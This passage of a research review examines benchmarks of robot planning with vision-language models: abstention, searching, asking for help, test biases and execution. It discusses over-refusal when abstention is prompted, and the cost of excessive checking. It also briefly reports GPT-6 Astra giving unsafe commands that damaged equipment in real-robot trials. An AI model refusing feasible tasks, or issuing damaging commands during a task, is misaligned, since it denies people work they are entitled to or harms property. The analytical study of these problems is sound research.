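Telling models about their mistakes helped only partly. In unrelated scenes, Qwen-14B's rate fell from 70.7% to 55.4% after general feedback and to 42.4% after feedback that named the invented objects.

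The models had to write goals, such as "soap in the washing machine", and had no obvious way to write "look for a washing machine first". So the results show that models readily include a missing object in a goal, but not whether they would search for it if they could.

In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) tested VLMs on real photographs. Their benchmark, RoboAbstention, pairs 1,250 images from robotics datasets with 6,069 instructions that a robot should not carry out as given. Some instructions name an object that isn't in the picture, some fit several objects equally well, and others are impossible or contradictory, such as handing over a block without touching it. A model passes if it declines, expresses uncertainty or asks for clarification.

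Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, abstaining on 39.0% of the instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model designed for robots, abstained on 16.5%. Across the six main models, the abstention rate was 41.3% when the object was missing but only 2.6% when several objects fitted the description. GPT-5.4 was another model that did worse with more reasoning.

The team also sorted GPT-5.4's failures by type. In the largest group, 964 cases, the model picked one of several possible targets without asking. In 430 cases it invented a target, and in 134 it relied on a state it had not verified. Another 287 cases were labelled "Search and Act" because the model planned to look for the object and then carry on. Searching may be sensible when the object could be in a drawer, so the benchmark can penalise a robot for the right response.

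Picking a target without asking isn't always harmful either. If any wooden block will do, the robot loses nothing by guessing, so by the rule above it shouldn't take time to ask.

Much of the failure seems to come from the prompt. On a sample of 1,000 instructions, adding a policy that said abstaining was a valid response raised Gemini Robotics ER 1.6's abstention rate from 18.2% to 90.8%, and GPT-5.4 Mini's from 15.4% to 88.3%. The models could evidently recognise many of these problems but didn't treat stopping as an option, which supports the measurement view. However, every instruction in the benchmark calls for abstention, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. The gain may partly reflect a new tendency to refuse even feasible requests.

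The controller may not catch the planner's mistake. In one example, *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, and the controller, a vision-language-action model, still reached for where the bottle usually stood and closed its gripper on air.

### Searching before giving up

One picture rarely proves that an object is absent. In *VLN-NF*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) require an agent to go to a named room in a scanned building, search it, and report whether it found the target. They made each impossible instruction from a possible one by replacing the target with a plausible object that the room doesn't contain. The test set of unfamiliar buildings has 718 pairs of possible and impossible instructions, so an agent that always gives the same answer is right half the time.

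Their main score requires the agent to reach the room and give the right answer. It then multiplies the share of the room's objects that came into view by

min(p/ℓ, ℓ/p),

where p is the length of the agent's search and ℓ the length of a reference search. An agent therefore loses points both for giving up early and for wandering.

The best system, the team's own ROAM, scored 6.1 out of 100. It reached the right room in 58.6% of runs, and in 37.6% of runs it both reached the room and answered correctly. So once in the right room, it answered correctly about 64% of the time, while random guessing would give 50%. The overall score is very low mostly because ROAM's searches were much longer or shorter than the reference, though many different routes through a room can be reasonable. ROAM ran on GPT-3.5 in this experiment. With GPT-4o it was right more often but searched more than twice as far,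 which lowered its score to 5.6.

In 55.7% of the cases where ROAM wrongly reported a target as missing, the agent had never reached the right room. Reporting a target as missing is also an unsupported assumption if the robot hasn't looked in the right place. Search was also a large problem in HumanCLAW, where many runs ended before the target came into view.

In *Imagine-TAMP* (2026), a VLM ranks the visible objects most likely to be hiding the target, and the robot uses this ranking to decide where to look first. A wrong guess delays the search but doesn't rule out the true location, because each unsuccessful look raises the estimated probability that the target is in one of the remaining places.

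Azran and colleagues use beliefs to make the plan itself safer. Their system, RoVLaP, asks a VLM about each fact in the scene and reads off the probabilities of "true", "false" and "null", where "null" means that the picture doesn't settle it. If "null" is the likeliest, the belief stays as it was. Otherwise the system rescales the other two to add up to 1 and updates the odds:

new odds = old odds × p(true) / p(false).

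If the initial chance of a full rack is 30% and the VLM, shown the open dishwasher, gives 90% for "full", the odds become (0.3/0.7) × (0.9/0.1) ≈ 3.9, or a probability of about 79%. A second picture with the same answer would raise this to 97%. The rule treats each picture as independent evidence, so a VLM that repeats the same mistake will make the robot increasingly certain of something false.

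RoVLaP then collects the most likely states until their total probability passes a threshold, and looks for one plan that works in all of them. With a threshold of 90%, the plan would have to work in the first three kitchens in the table above. In one test task, a bowl was hidden in a closed cabinet. A VLM that planned directly treated the bowl as reachable and tried to grasp it. RoVLaP opened the cabinet first, which does no harm if the bowl is elsewhere.

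The team compared RoVLaP with two other methods on ViPlan's household tasks, after removing the information about hidden objects that the original benchmark supplied. All three used GPT-4.1. The table shows the percentage of tasks each method completed.

| Method | Simple | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLM plans directly | 20.0 | 7.1 | 33.3 |
| VLM describes one state, a program plans | 40.0 | 21.4 | 0.0 |
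| RoVLaP | 86.7 | 57.1 | 66.7 |

Judging by the percentages, the three columns cover only about 15, 14 and 9 runs, but RoVLaP's lead is large in all of them. On medium and hard tasks, its first plan was valid no more often than the single-state method's, so its advantage there probably came from updating the belief as the robot moved. RoVLaP doesn't yet weigh the value of a look against the effort it takes, which the team leaves for future work.

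*Grounded in Imagination* (Li, Weng and colleagues, 2026) introduces BeliefAct, a planner that can choose an action just to find something out. A language model generates its own questions, such as where the chocolate is, and lists possible answers. It gives each answer a probability, an action that would test it and the result to expect if it is right. If the model predicts that the chocolate is in the cabinet but the cabinet is empty, it rejects that answer and tries the shelf. *Tru-POMDP* (2025) also uses a language model to propose what hidden spaces contain, but it combines these guesses with formal Bayesian updates.

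BeliefAct completed 86.7% of 240 simulated household episodes. With a limit of 60 rounds, it completed 75.0%, compared with 65.0% to 67.5% for four other planners. In half the tasks, objects moved while the robot wasn't looking, so its record could go out of date. BeliefAct saved rounds in these tasks only after it had observed such a change, which suggests the gain came from revising its beliefs. The planner received the scene as text from the simulator, so the result doesn't show how well BeliefAct would work if a VLM misread the scene.

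### KnowNo: asking when the model is unsure

Some facts are quicker to ask about than to look for, and some, such as which mug a person wants, aren't visible anywhere. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot should ask. A language model's stated confidence is often unreliable, so KnowNo first measures how it relates to being right. It uses a statistical technique called conformal prediction:

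1. The language model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a confidence score between 0 and 1.
3. Beforehand, the team collects about 400 example situations with known right answers. For each one, it records 1 minus the model's confidence in the right answer.
4. The team chooses an acceptable error rate ε and finds the value q that covers a share of slightly more than 1 − ε of these records.
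5. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

For ε = 15% and 400 examples, the basic method sorts the records from smallest to largest and takes the 341st. If this value is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.2. If "load the mug" has 0.55 and "empty the rack first" has 0.30, the robot keeps both and asks.

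The options kept then include the right one at least 85% of the time, provided new situations resemble the examples. This holds even if the model's confidence scores are unreliable, because a worse model leaves more options and the robot asks for help more often. In a kitchen test, KnowNo needed help in 67% of cases with PaLM-2L, a Google model, and 86% with GPT-3.5, at about the same rate of correct plans. For plans with several steps, KnowNo calibrates on whole sequences, using the lowest confidence the model gave to any correct step.

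KnowNo was tested on a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a person's partly unstated preferences. With a target of 75% success, it reached 74%, compared with 38% for a robot that never asked. But KnowNo asked at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. A simpler method that added up the model's raw confidences would have asked at 87% of steps for the same nominal target.

The guarantee is an average, so a robot could meet it by doing well on easy tasks and badly on rare ones. It also assumes the text given to the model describes the relevant objects correctly, the robot can carry out the chosen step, and the person answers faithfully. KnowNo therefore handles an ambiguous request better than a full rack that is out of sight and missing from the description. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) extends the approach to a VLM that checks a robot's proposed actions, and the robot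 asks about the whole set of plausible choices.

### When a question gets no answer

Asking helps only if the planner can use the reply. *A Persian Vision-Language-Action Dataset and Benchmark*, from October 2026, contains 258 instructions about 230 photographs of homes and offices. The team labelled 23 of the instructions ambiguous and 13 impossible, and stored a clarifying question and its answer for each ambiguous one.

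Before planning, a model may ask up to three rounds of questions. A second model plays the user and answers only from the stored reply. If the reply doesn't contain the answer, it responds "don't know".

The team examined its best system's 12 lowest-scoring plans for the 99 test instructions. In five of them, the model asked a reasonable question, such as which of two keyboards the person meant, but the simulated user couldn't answer, so the planner chose an object arbitrarily. The team attributes much of this to the automated user, since a real person could usually answer. Still, a planner shouldn't guess when the user can't answer its question, at least when a wrong guess would have serious consequences.

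In the sample, the planner also made the errors mentioned earlier, attempting three impossible tasks, such as one with a bag too small for a laptop, and refusing two possible ones. One of these refusals also followed unanswered questions, so the planner could either guess or refuse when its questions went unanswered.

Twelve cases are too few to estimate how common these errors are. They were also deliberately chosen as the worst cases, and any plan that wrongly treats a task as possible or impossible scores zero, which makes such errors more likely to appear in the sample. The team's comparison of planning methods can't show whether clarifying questions help, because none of the 39 instructions it used is ambiguous.

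### The cost of too much caution

A planner that always checks or asks is of little use. Suppose a plan depends on 20 hidden facts, each of which has a 1% chance of being wrong and would waste ten minutes if it were. At a minute per check, checking them all would take 20 minutes and save an average of two. The robot should check only the rack.

Questions also take up a person's time. The robot in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) asks only when its uncertainty about the person's goal exceeds the cost of interrupting. That cost is highest just after a question and then falls steadily, which discourages the robot from asking several in a row. The method measures uncertainty by entropy,

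H = −Σ p(g) log p(g),

where p(g) is the probability of goal g. With logarithms to base 2, two equally likely mugs give an entropy of 1, and a 90–10 split gives about 0.47. Entropy ignores what a mistake would cost, however. Choosing between two identical mugs scores the same as choosing between a plastic bowl and a metal one for the microwave.

Asking more questions doesn't reliably improve results. In *PACT* (2026), a study of robots that assist people over several days, a model prompted with examples was highly accurate but asked questions more often than any other method. Without the examples, it still asked often, but asking helped it less. Models trained to decide when to ask achieved strong accuracy with fewer questions.

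A test of excessive caution needs tasks that the robot should carry out as well as ones it shouldn't. Su and colleagues pair the two, as does *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026), which matches each task that has a false premise with a feasible version from the same starting position. The feasible version also shows whether the robot can do the task at all, which helps distinguish a correct refusal from a failure to move.

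## Whether the tests measure planning

According to the measurement view, test scores can be too high, too low or unstable, and researchers can misjudge why a model failed. There is good evidence for each problem, though much of it comes from tests of image question answering and robot movement policies rather than written plans.

### Answers that the text gives away

The no-vision control tests what a model can already answer without images, so it can miss shortcuts that the model could learn from training on similar questions. If most videos in a counting test contain two mugs, a model trained on similar questions can learn to answer "two" without using the video, while a model without that training won't know to.

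Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, measure how many such patterns a test contains:

1. Divide the test questions at random into five parts.
2. Train a language model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions and correct answers in four of the parts, with no images or video.
3. Have it answer the fifth part.
4. Repeat until every part has had its turn as the fifth, and average the scores.
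5. Subtract the score that the same model gets without this training.

On VSI-Bench, which asks questions about video tours of rooms, training raised the text-only score from 24.7 to 42.7. The gain was almost as large when no room appeared in both the training and test questions, so the model was not just reusing facts about rooms in the training data. More than half of the counting answers are "2", and sizes are easy to guess for objects such as dishwashers, which are nearly all the same size.

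Simply testing a model without images can miss this weakness. Before training, Qwen2-7B without images scored about the same on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (25.5) as on MMStar (24.2), a test designed to require them. Training added 13.6 points on the VSI-Bench questions but only 5.4 on MMStar.

The team also trained a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on 10,000 questions made from VSI-Bench's templates but about other rooms. Its score rose by 20.4 points with video and by 18.8 without. Most of the gain could therefore have come from patterns in the text rather than better spatial understanding. The same may be true of other models that score well on VSI-Bench after training on similar questions.

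The team made a cleaner version, VSI-Bench-Debiased, by writing filters for each type of question and removing 2,768 of the 5,130 questions. The table shows the trained LLaVA-Video-7B's scores on both versions.

| | Original | Cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| With video | 57.1 | 48.7 |
| Without video | 44.7 | 32.0 |
| Difference | 12.4 | 16.7 |

Removing the same number of questions at random left the difference at 12.4, so the filters did pick out questions that models could answer without the video. But training on the 10,000 questions still raised the no-video score on the cleaned version from 20.3 to 32.0, so some of these patterns remain. The filters also changed the mix of questions, removing 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and only 2% of the easy ones, so Brown and colleagues don't offer the cleaned version as a direct replacement.

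Causal-Plan-Bench seems to have less of this problem, since even the model trained on similar questions fell to about chance on multiple choice when the images were removed.

Partial credit can also make a planner look better than it is. *SCOPER* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested VLMs on planning 870 simulated household tasks whose instructions leave out facts such as which dishes are dirty. With black images in place of the camera's view, no model completed more than 7.4% of the tasks, but the strongest model carried out 41.5% of the actions in the reference solutions. A score based on overlap with a reference plan would give that model substantial credit for a plan made without seeing the scene.

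### Scenes that suggest only one task

A robot can also succeed without using the instruction. If a policy's training data includes dirty mugs beside an open dishwasher only when the task is to load them, the policy can load them whatever the person asks for.

*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) tested policies by naming a different target in the instruction while leaving the scene unchanged. The policies still completed the original task in 69.5% to 95.3% of runs and the requested one in at most 11.5%.

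Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, built a benchmark in which the scene doesn't reveal the task. They measure how much the instruction matters by scene entropy, the uncertainty about the task that remains once the starting scene is known:

H = −Σₛ p(s) Σₜ p(t | s) log₂ p(t | s).

Here p(s) is the share of training demonstrations that start from scene s, and p(t | s) is the share of those that carry out task t. The entropy H is 0 bits if every scene has only one task and 4 bits if every scene has 16 equally common tasks. RoboFollow has 75 tasks in six starting scenes and an entropy of 3.78 bits, compared with 0.88 bits for LIBERO, an older benchmark.

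The team fine-tuned nine policies on 50 demonstrations per task and tested them at four levels. The first repeats the training conditions. The second moves the objects but keeps the instruction, the third keeps the layout but recombines familiar words into a new instruction, and the fourth changes both. For example, a policy might learn to pick up the block to the right of the red ball. At the second level, the team swaps the positions of the red ball and a green one, so the same instruction refers to a different block.

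An execution score records whether the robot completed each stage of the task, and a separate intent score records whether it chose the right object, place or action. The table shows intent scores out of 100 for the scene that tests spatial relations.

| Policy | As trained | Objects moved | New instruction | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.1 | 45.5 | 58.0 | 44.9 |
| π0 | 98.2 | 0.0 | 4.1 | 15.7 |
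| ACoT-VLA | 100.0 | 8.7 | 60.9 | 48.0 |
| FastWAM | 83.1 | 0.0 | 13.0 | 41.9 |
| π0.5, empty instruction | 16.0 | 0.5 | 16.6 | 17.4 |

The movements needed at every level appear in the training data, so unfamiliar movements don't explain the drop. In the last row, π0.5 scores very low without an instruction, so it does use the instruction in these scenes. But it seems to use the words partly as a label for a memorised movement, since its score falls by more than half when the objects are moved.

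The narrow training may account for much of this. Guo and colleagues didn't test whether more varied layouts would help. In a small trial on a real robot, π0.5 succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts with familiar instructions and 6 of 40 with new ones, but the two sets of instructions may differ in difficulty.

None of the nine policies is a VLM that writes plans, and a VLM may understand more than a policy built on it can use. Qwen3-VL-4B correctly answered 19 of 20 questions about one of the scenes, but a policy built on the same model had an intent score of only 6.3 in that scene once the objects had moved. The test design would also work for planners. A researcher could show a model the same mug video with the instructions "load every mug", "load only the blue mug" and "leave the mugs where they are", and check that the plan changes each time.

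### Equivalent questions with different answers

Rewording a question can change a model's score even when the meaning stays the same. In *Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition*, Khemlani, Tran and colleagues (2025) tested this with TableTest, a set of computer-generated pictures of objects on a table. They showed three small VLMs all 4,032 pictures with two objects side by side and asked about left and right in eight ways. They also replaced each picture with two sentences, such as "The blender is on the left side of the table." The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two of the models and four of the question types.

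| Question | Llama 3.2, picture | Llama 3.2, text | Idefics2, picture | Idefics2, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this statement true or false? | 86 | 99 | 95 | 99 |
| Which of four statements does not hold? | 44 | 85 | 43 | 86 |
| Is A to the left or to the right of B? | 98 | 98 | 85 | 100 |
| Fill in both objects: "The … is to the left of the …" | 26 | 96 | 39 | 88 |

Llama 3.2 almost always tells left from right in pictures when asked the third question, but it fails most of the time when asked the fourth. Some of that gap is expected, because filling in two names is harder than choosing between two words.

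Smaller changes in wording give clearer evidence. The three models averaged 89% accuracy on "Is A to the left of, or to the right of B?" and 66% when "right" came before "left". When one of them, InstructBLIP, had to fill in the direction, it was correct 92% of the time if the answer was "left" and 12% if it was "right", probably because it wrote "left" most of the time. A test that used only one of the two wordings would have made InstructBLIP look either very good or very bad.

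*Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that VLMs that generate text rarely changed their answer to a true-or-false statement when "left" was replaced with "right".

These models are old and small, but newer ones still contradict themselves on harder questions. *Seeking in Space* (2026) pairs questions about perspective by swapping the object the viewer stands at with the one the viewer faces, so the correct answers are mirror images. When proprietary models explored the scene themselves, 10% to 37% of their pairs of answers weren't mirror images. Each of these pairs contains at least one wrong answer, so a rate of 37% means at least 18.5% of the individual answers are wrong. The models' comparisons of distances almost never contradicted their own estimates.

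Contradictions can therefore reveal errors without an answer key, but they don't show that wording is the cause. On the benchmark's oracle route, three of the strongest models contradicted themselves in fewer than 2.5% of cases, which suggests that the main difficulty was gathering the right views.

The order of the options also affects scores. *AgentVQA* (Gupta, Konan and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 multiple-choice questions about robotics, first-person video, spatial planning, games and the use of apps and websites. For five models on part of the test, shuffling the options moved average accuracy between 51.7% and 57.0%. A lead of one or two percentage points may therefore depend on the order of the options.

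Faulty questions can lower scores too. The team took its questions from 23 existing datasets, including VSI-Bench and EgoPlan-Bench. Two VLMs screened out about 45% of the candidates, and people then rejected about 60% of the rest as ambiguous, wrong or too easy. One question asked for the next step in deleting an account, but either of two options could lead there. Benchmarks that score plans have the same problem when they accept only one of many valid ways to order the steps.

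Across 12 models, the ranking on AgentVQA's spatial planning questions closely matched the ranking on SpatialWorld, a test in which models act in simulated environments (rank correlation 0.895). This supports using such questions to compare models, even if the questions are imperfect, but it doesn't show how often a given model's plans would work.

### Who decides why a model failed

Suppose a model writes "The dishwasher is open, so I will put mug A in the rack", but the dishwasher is shut. A person reading this would probably blame perception. A program that checks only the actions would report a missing "open" step and might call it a planning error. A language model choosing from a list of causes could give either answer, depending on which causes are listed.

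| Who assigns the cause | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| People reading explanations or reviewing runs | They can recognise unusual causes | The model's explanation may not match how it reached its answer |
| Fixed rules applied to logged runs | The same run always gets the same label | The label may claim more than the log shows |
| A model choosing from a list | It can label thousands of errors cheaply | It may share the tested model's blind spots, and the list may lack the real cause |

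People can apply such labels consistently. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026), three reviewers independently labelled 30 failed robot runs without knowing which version of the system had produced them. Their majority choice matched the original label in 27 cases. But agreement shows only that people interpret a run the same way, and they could all be wrong about what happened inside the model.

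More detailed categories help distinguish the causes of errors. *Fine-MFA* (2026) has annotators trace an error to one of six stages: observing, describing what was observed, keeping information across steps, reasoning, acting, and checking the result. A robot that forgets an open door therefore gets a different label from one that never noticed it.

Rules for labeling failures work best when the label describes only what the log contains. Wei and colleagues count how often a model stops too early or repeats a command, which requires no guess about why it did so. By contrast, the HumanCLAW rules infer that a model is unaware of being stuck. *VLAN* labels a run a "pure planning failure" when the model names the right obstacle but its route fails, which happened in 23.3% of runs for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Yet the paper also cautions that such a model may have misjudged the obstacle's position.

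For AgentVQA, Gupta and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro explain its answers and drew up a list of typical errors for each subject from a sample. Gemini then assigned one label to each of its own wrong answers, given the correct answer and its explanation. People reviewed 100 of these labels and found them accurate.

In robotics, 65% of the errors were "spatial confusion". In spatial planning, 62% were "viewpoint gaps", in which the model recognised the objects but misjudged their arrangement in depth. The team concludes that most failures happen before high-level planning begins.

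This conclusion is weaker for robot planning than it looks from the percentages. The robotics list has five labels, and none is specifically for a missing prerequisite. Many of the robotics questions ask for a grasp point, a path or a spatial relation, which leaves little room for planning errors. Models may also be unreliable judges of longer runs. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), a survey, reports that even frontier models did very poorly at finding the step where an agent went wrong.

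### How perception and reasoning can both get most of the blame

Researchers draw the line between perception and reasoning in different places. VSI-Bench counts mistakes about distance, direction and viewpoint as spatial reasoning, while AgentVQA puts similar mistakes under perception and building a picture of the scene. Two teams could therefore agree on what a model got wrong and still report different causes.

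The two explanations can also overlap. Suppose a model makes 100 errors. A better description of the scene repairs 60, a stronger reasoner repairs 55, and 35 errors are in both groups. One team could correctly report that better perception repairs most errors, and another could report the same about better reasoning. Only better perception repairs 25 of the errors, only better reasoning repairs 20, and neither change repairs another 20. Readers who see only the totals of 60 and 55 can't tell how many errors either change would repair.

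The share of errors that come from perception also depends on the rest of the system. In *SCOPE* (2026), small language models control a camera and a VLM answers questions about its images. Stronger language models made fewer planning errors, so perception made up a larger share of the errors that remained. Counting every perception error as correct would raise average accuracy from 66.2% to 82.0%. That is an upper limit, since a run could still fail later even if its perception error were corrected.

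### Giving the model a correct scene

A more direct test is to correct what the model knows about the scene and run the task again. For the mug task, a researcher could compare the plans that a model writes from:

- The images alone.
- The images and the model's own description of them.
- The images and a correct description, such as "the dishwasher door is shut and the gripper is empty".
- The images, the correct description and a list of each action's prerequisites.

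The second condition shows whether putting the scene into words makes a difference by itself. If the model adds "open the dishwasher" only in the third condition, it had probably misread the door or failed to use what it saw. If it adds the step only in the fourth, it needed help with the prerequisite. If it leaves the step out every time, it is failing to use facts and rules it already has.

The description must not contain the solution, as it would if it included "Open the door before loading". TableTest's text versions come close to this because they state which object is on the left. Llama 3.2's rise from 26% to 96% on the fill-in question therefore shows that it could use the spatial relation when it was given, but not that it could work out a layout from simpler facts.

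Describing a scene in words can also lose details. In *Perception or Reasoning?*, Yang and colleagues tested this by having four models answer questions from their own descriptions instead of the images. Average accuracy fell by only 0.1 to 3.4 points, depending on the model. The loss could be larger for robots, which need exact positions.

Results from this kind of test vary. In *OmniSmartHome* (2026), an agent uses video and sound to work out what a person at home wants. When the simulator supplied the exact positions of people and sounds, the share of goals the agent identified correctly rose only from 47.1% to 51.1%, so better perception of those positions would still leave almost half of the answers wrong.

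The method can also test other parts of a system. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) uses separate checks for perception, memory, planning and decisions in navigation. It checks perception against the output of another image-recognition model, so an error in that output could lead to a failure being attributed to the wrong part.

In Wei and colleagues' household tasks, telling a model whether its last action had worked raised its success rate by 6.8 to 12.4 percentage points, at least three times the gain from telling it the true states of the objects in view. A model that knew those states before and after an action could often have worked out whether the action had succeeded, so the difference suggests that much of the trouble lay in judging what had changed. Labeling these failures as either "perception" or "planning" would obscure that.

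## What happens when the plans are carried out

Someone grading a written plan assumes that the earlier steps went well, but a robot has to start each step from the actual result of the previous one. If the robot sets mug A in the rack at a slant, "mug A in the rack" is true and the plan is still correct on paper, but mug B may no longer fit beside it.

A robot may be unable to carry out a correct plan, and it can still succeed with a faulty one if the model notices the mistake and changes course.

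### Robots' Last Exam

Robots' Last Exam, released on 28 November 2026, tests whether a model can do a job from beginning to end, such as making milk tea, making coffee or scanning goods at a till. According to Sina's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026), the team started from 5,070 candidate tasks in a database of occupations, then used staff manuals, recipes, equipment instructions and videos of workers to turn job descriptions into exact requirements.

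The model gets roughly the information a new employee would have, but no step-by-step instructions. In the simulator, coffee grounds compact under pressure, and a barcode scanner registers an item only if the code is in its view. A separate program checks the finished product, some rules about the process, and whether the result is stable. The team accepted a workflow only after a reference agent that could read the simulator's internal state had completed it.

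Nine models attempted 16 complete workflows in two modes. In the first, the model moved two free-floating grippers and a camera. In the second, it attempted the same workflows with a simulated Astribot S1, a mobile robot whose two arms have the joint limits of a real machine.

Claude Fable 5.2 completed five workflows with the free grippers, Claude Opus 5.5 completed two and GPT-6.2 Astra completed one. No model completed any with the S1. Each model attempted each workflow only once, so a difference of one or two workflows means little.

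Fable 5.2 used 38% of its tool calls for programming and file operations, such as processing camera images to see details better. GPT-6.2 Astra, Qwen4-Max and Kimi K3.1 Pro wrote no code and spent 83% to 87% of their calls on movement commands. The code may have helped Fable 5.2, but only a rerun without the programming tools would show how much. Fable 5.2 was also slow, averaging about five hours and 54 million input tokens per workflow.

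The S1 adds prerequisites that don't apply to the free grippers. Before the robot can grasp a cup, its base must be close enough, and the arm needs a path that doesn't hit the coffee machine. A model can choose the right steps and still fail on these. Every model scored zero, so the scores don't show how close any of them came, or whether they failed at planning or at movement. Sina's article doesn't specify whether the reference agent used the S1, so some workflows may be exceptionally hard for that robot.

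Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests what AI models can do, found a similar pattern. Models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but they could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller or used simple orientation tools.

Robots' Last Exam also compared its simulator with a real two-armed robot on three short tasks: pouring water, wiping a whiteboard and lifting a rubbish bag. GPT-6 Astra wrote the control programs and debugged them in simulation, and the same programs then ran in the simulator and on the real robot. They succeeded 85.6% of the time on the real robot, and each task's success rate was 8 to 13 percentage points lower than in simulation. This is good evidence that the simulated physics is realistic, but the check didn't include a complete workflow or the S1.

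### Why step success rates don't simply multiply

Opus 5.5 passed 39 of 80 separate subtasks (48.75%) but only 2 of the 16 workflows (12.5%). People often explain such a gap by multiplying. If the subtasks divide evenly among the workflows, each workflow has five. Five independent steps, each with a 48.75% chance of success, would all succeed with probability

0.4875⁵ ≈ 0.028.

With a 2.8% chance of completing each workflow, Opus 5.5 would complete about 0.4 of the 16 on average, so it did better than expected. This could be luck, since a model with those odds would complete two or more about 7% of the time. But the calculation also relies on two assumptions that are unlikely to hold.

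First, it assumes that a step's chance of success doesn't depend on how the earlier steps went. The exact formula for five steps is

P(all) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3) × P(5 | 1, 2, 3, 4),

where P(2 | 1) is the chance that step 2 succeeds after step 1 has succeeded, and so on. The subtask tests measure something else, because each begins from a correct state that the team prepared. In a workflow, the coffee grounds may be a little loose or the cup slightly out of place when the next step begins. Such errors push the true rate below the simple product. A model that notices a loose cup and straightens it pushes the rate back up.

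Second, the calculation assumes that all subtasks are equally hard. The table shows three invented cases, all with five independent steps per workflow and an average step success rate of 48.75%.

| Difficulty of the steps | Step success rates | Workflows completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 48.75% each | 2.8 |
| Half the workflows easy, half hard | 80% in easy ones, 17.5% in hard ones | 16.4 |
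| One very hard step in every workflow | 5% for that step, 59.7% for the other four | 0.6 |

When some workflows are much easier than others, successful steps cluster in the easier ones, and more of those are completed. But most runs fail at a very hard step if every workflow contains one, however well the other steps go.

Both assumptions can fail at once. Suppose that in the easy workflows of the second case, bad starting states lower the success rate of each of the last four steps from 80% to 70%. The completion rate then falls from 16.4% to 9.6%, or from about 2.6 workflows out of 16 to about 1.5. Opus 5.5 completed two, which is consistent with either rate, so we can't tell from the published totals how much harm the inherited errors did. The team could measure this by running each subtask twice, once from the prepared state and once from the state in which the model had left the workplace.

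### General models against trained robot policies

No model could do a whole job with the S1, but in other studies from 2026 a general-purpose model outperformed policies trained specifically to move robots. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on all 42 simulated tabletop tasks in RoboDojo and compared its scores with those published for 40 trained policies.

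Astra received three camera views and the positions of the robot's arms, but no depth measurements or object positions. It chose where each gripper should go, making up to 100 decisions per run. Conventional motion-planning software turned these targets into joint movements and rejected any that the arm couldn't reach.

The table compares Astra's success rates, in per cent, with those of DM0.5, the best of the trained policies.

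| Task group | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 30.50 | 10.95 |
| Precision | 4.00 | 16.75 |
| Long tasks | 8.25 | 19.50 |
| Memory | 38.67 | 47.44 |
| Open-ended instructions | 31.00 | 2.08 |
| Average | 22.48 | 19.34 |

Astra leads overall but trails in three of the five groups. Without the open-ended tasks, DM0.5 would lead 23.7% to 20.4%. Astra also received a written description of each task and its scoring stages, which the trained policies did not. However, these runs used a fairly plain harness, and Astra has done much better on RoboDojo with other harnesses.

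The result doesn't extend to general-purpose models as a group. With the same interface, GPT-5.5 succeeded 0.88% of the time and DeepSeek-Flash 1.92%. The size of Astra's lead over these models was hard to predict from tests without a robot. Astra was only modestly better than GPT-5.5 at drawing floor plans, but it succeeded about 25 times as often on RoboDojo.

Some of Astra's failures came after it had made the right choice. In a mahjong task, it picked the tile that matched its opponent's play but completed none of its 50 runs, while the best trained policy succeeded in 90%. When building a tower, it knocked over the existing blocks while reaching for the next one, and completed 2% of runs, compared with 78.7% for the best policy. The trained policies were weaker at choosing what to do. None exceeded 5% at arranging number blocks to make the largest number, which Astra did in 60% of runs.

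*Astranomy*, a study by Yang, Khetan and Zhang at NVIDIA, also had Astra control the robot directly. *JustRUA* (2026) describes this set-up as a native robot policy with action chunking, where the model outputs a short series of movements at a time. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) cites *Astranomy* and the RoboDojo study as evidence that Astra beats the best VLAs at manipulation.

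Astra's lead is much larger on RoboMME, a set of 16 manipulation tasks that require memory. According to *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026), Astra completed 737 of 800 runs (92.1%) when it directed the gripper itself. The best trained policy on the leaderboard scored 60.8%, or 75.5% with nine times more training data. A system that used Astra only as a planner scored 79.1%. Giving the movements to a separate controller therefore does not always help, although these systems also differ in other ways.

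Astra also matched or beat the human reference score on three of RoboMME's four counting tasks, though the people used a different interface. VLMs do much worse when they count objects across a fixed set of pictures. These results don't contradict each other, because the tasks differ and Plan-Bench didn't include Astra.

*VICTR* (2026) reports a pilot study in which Astra controlled two robot arms directly. The paper describes Astra as a capable planner limited by physical execution, at which robot-specific policies are still better. Zhang and colleagues stopped their trials on real hardware because Astra repeatedly gave unreasonable or unsafe commands, some of which damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt.

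Speed is another obstacle. Huxiu's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026) reports that Astra took 18.56 seconds to make a single decision, and that putting a pen in a holder took four hours and cost $55. The article mentions a BMW production line that loads a part every 37 seconds, slightly less time than Astra would need for two decisions. It also reports that Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but succeeded only twice with a round puzzle.

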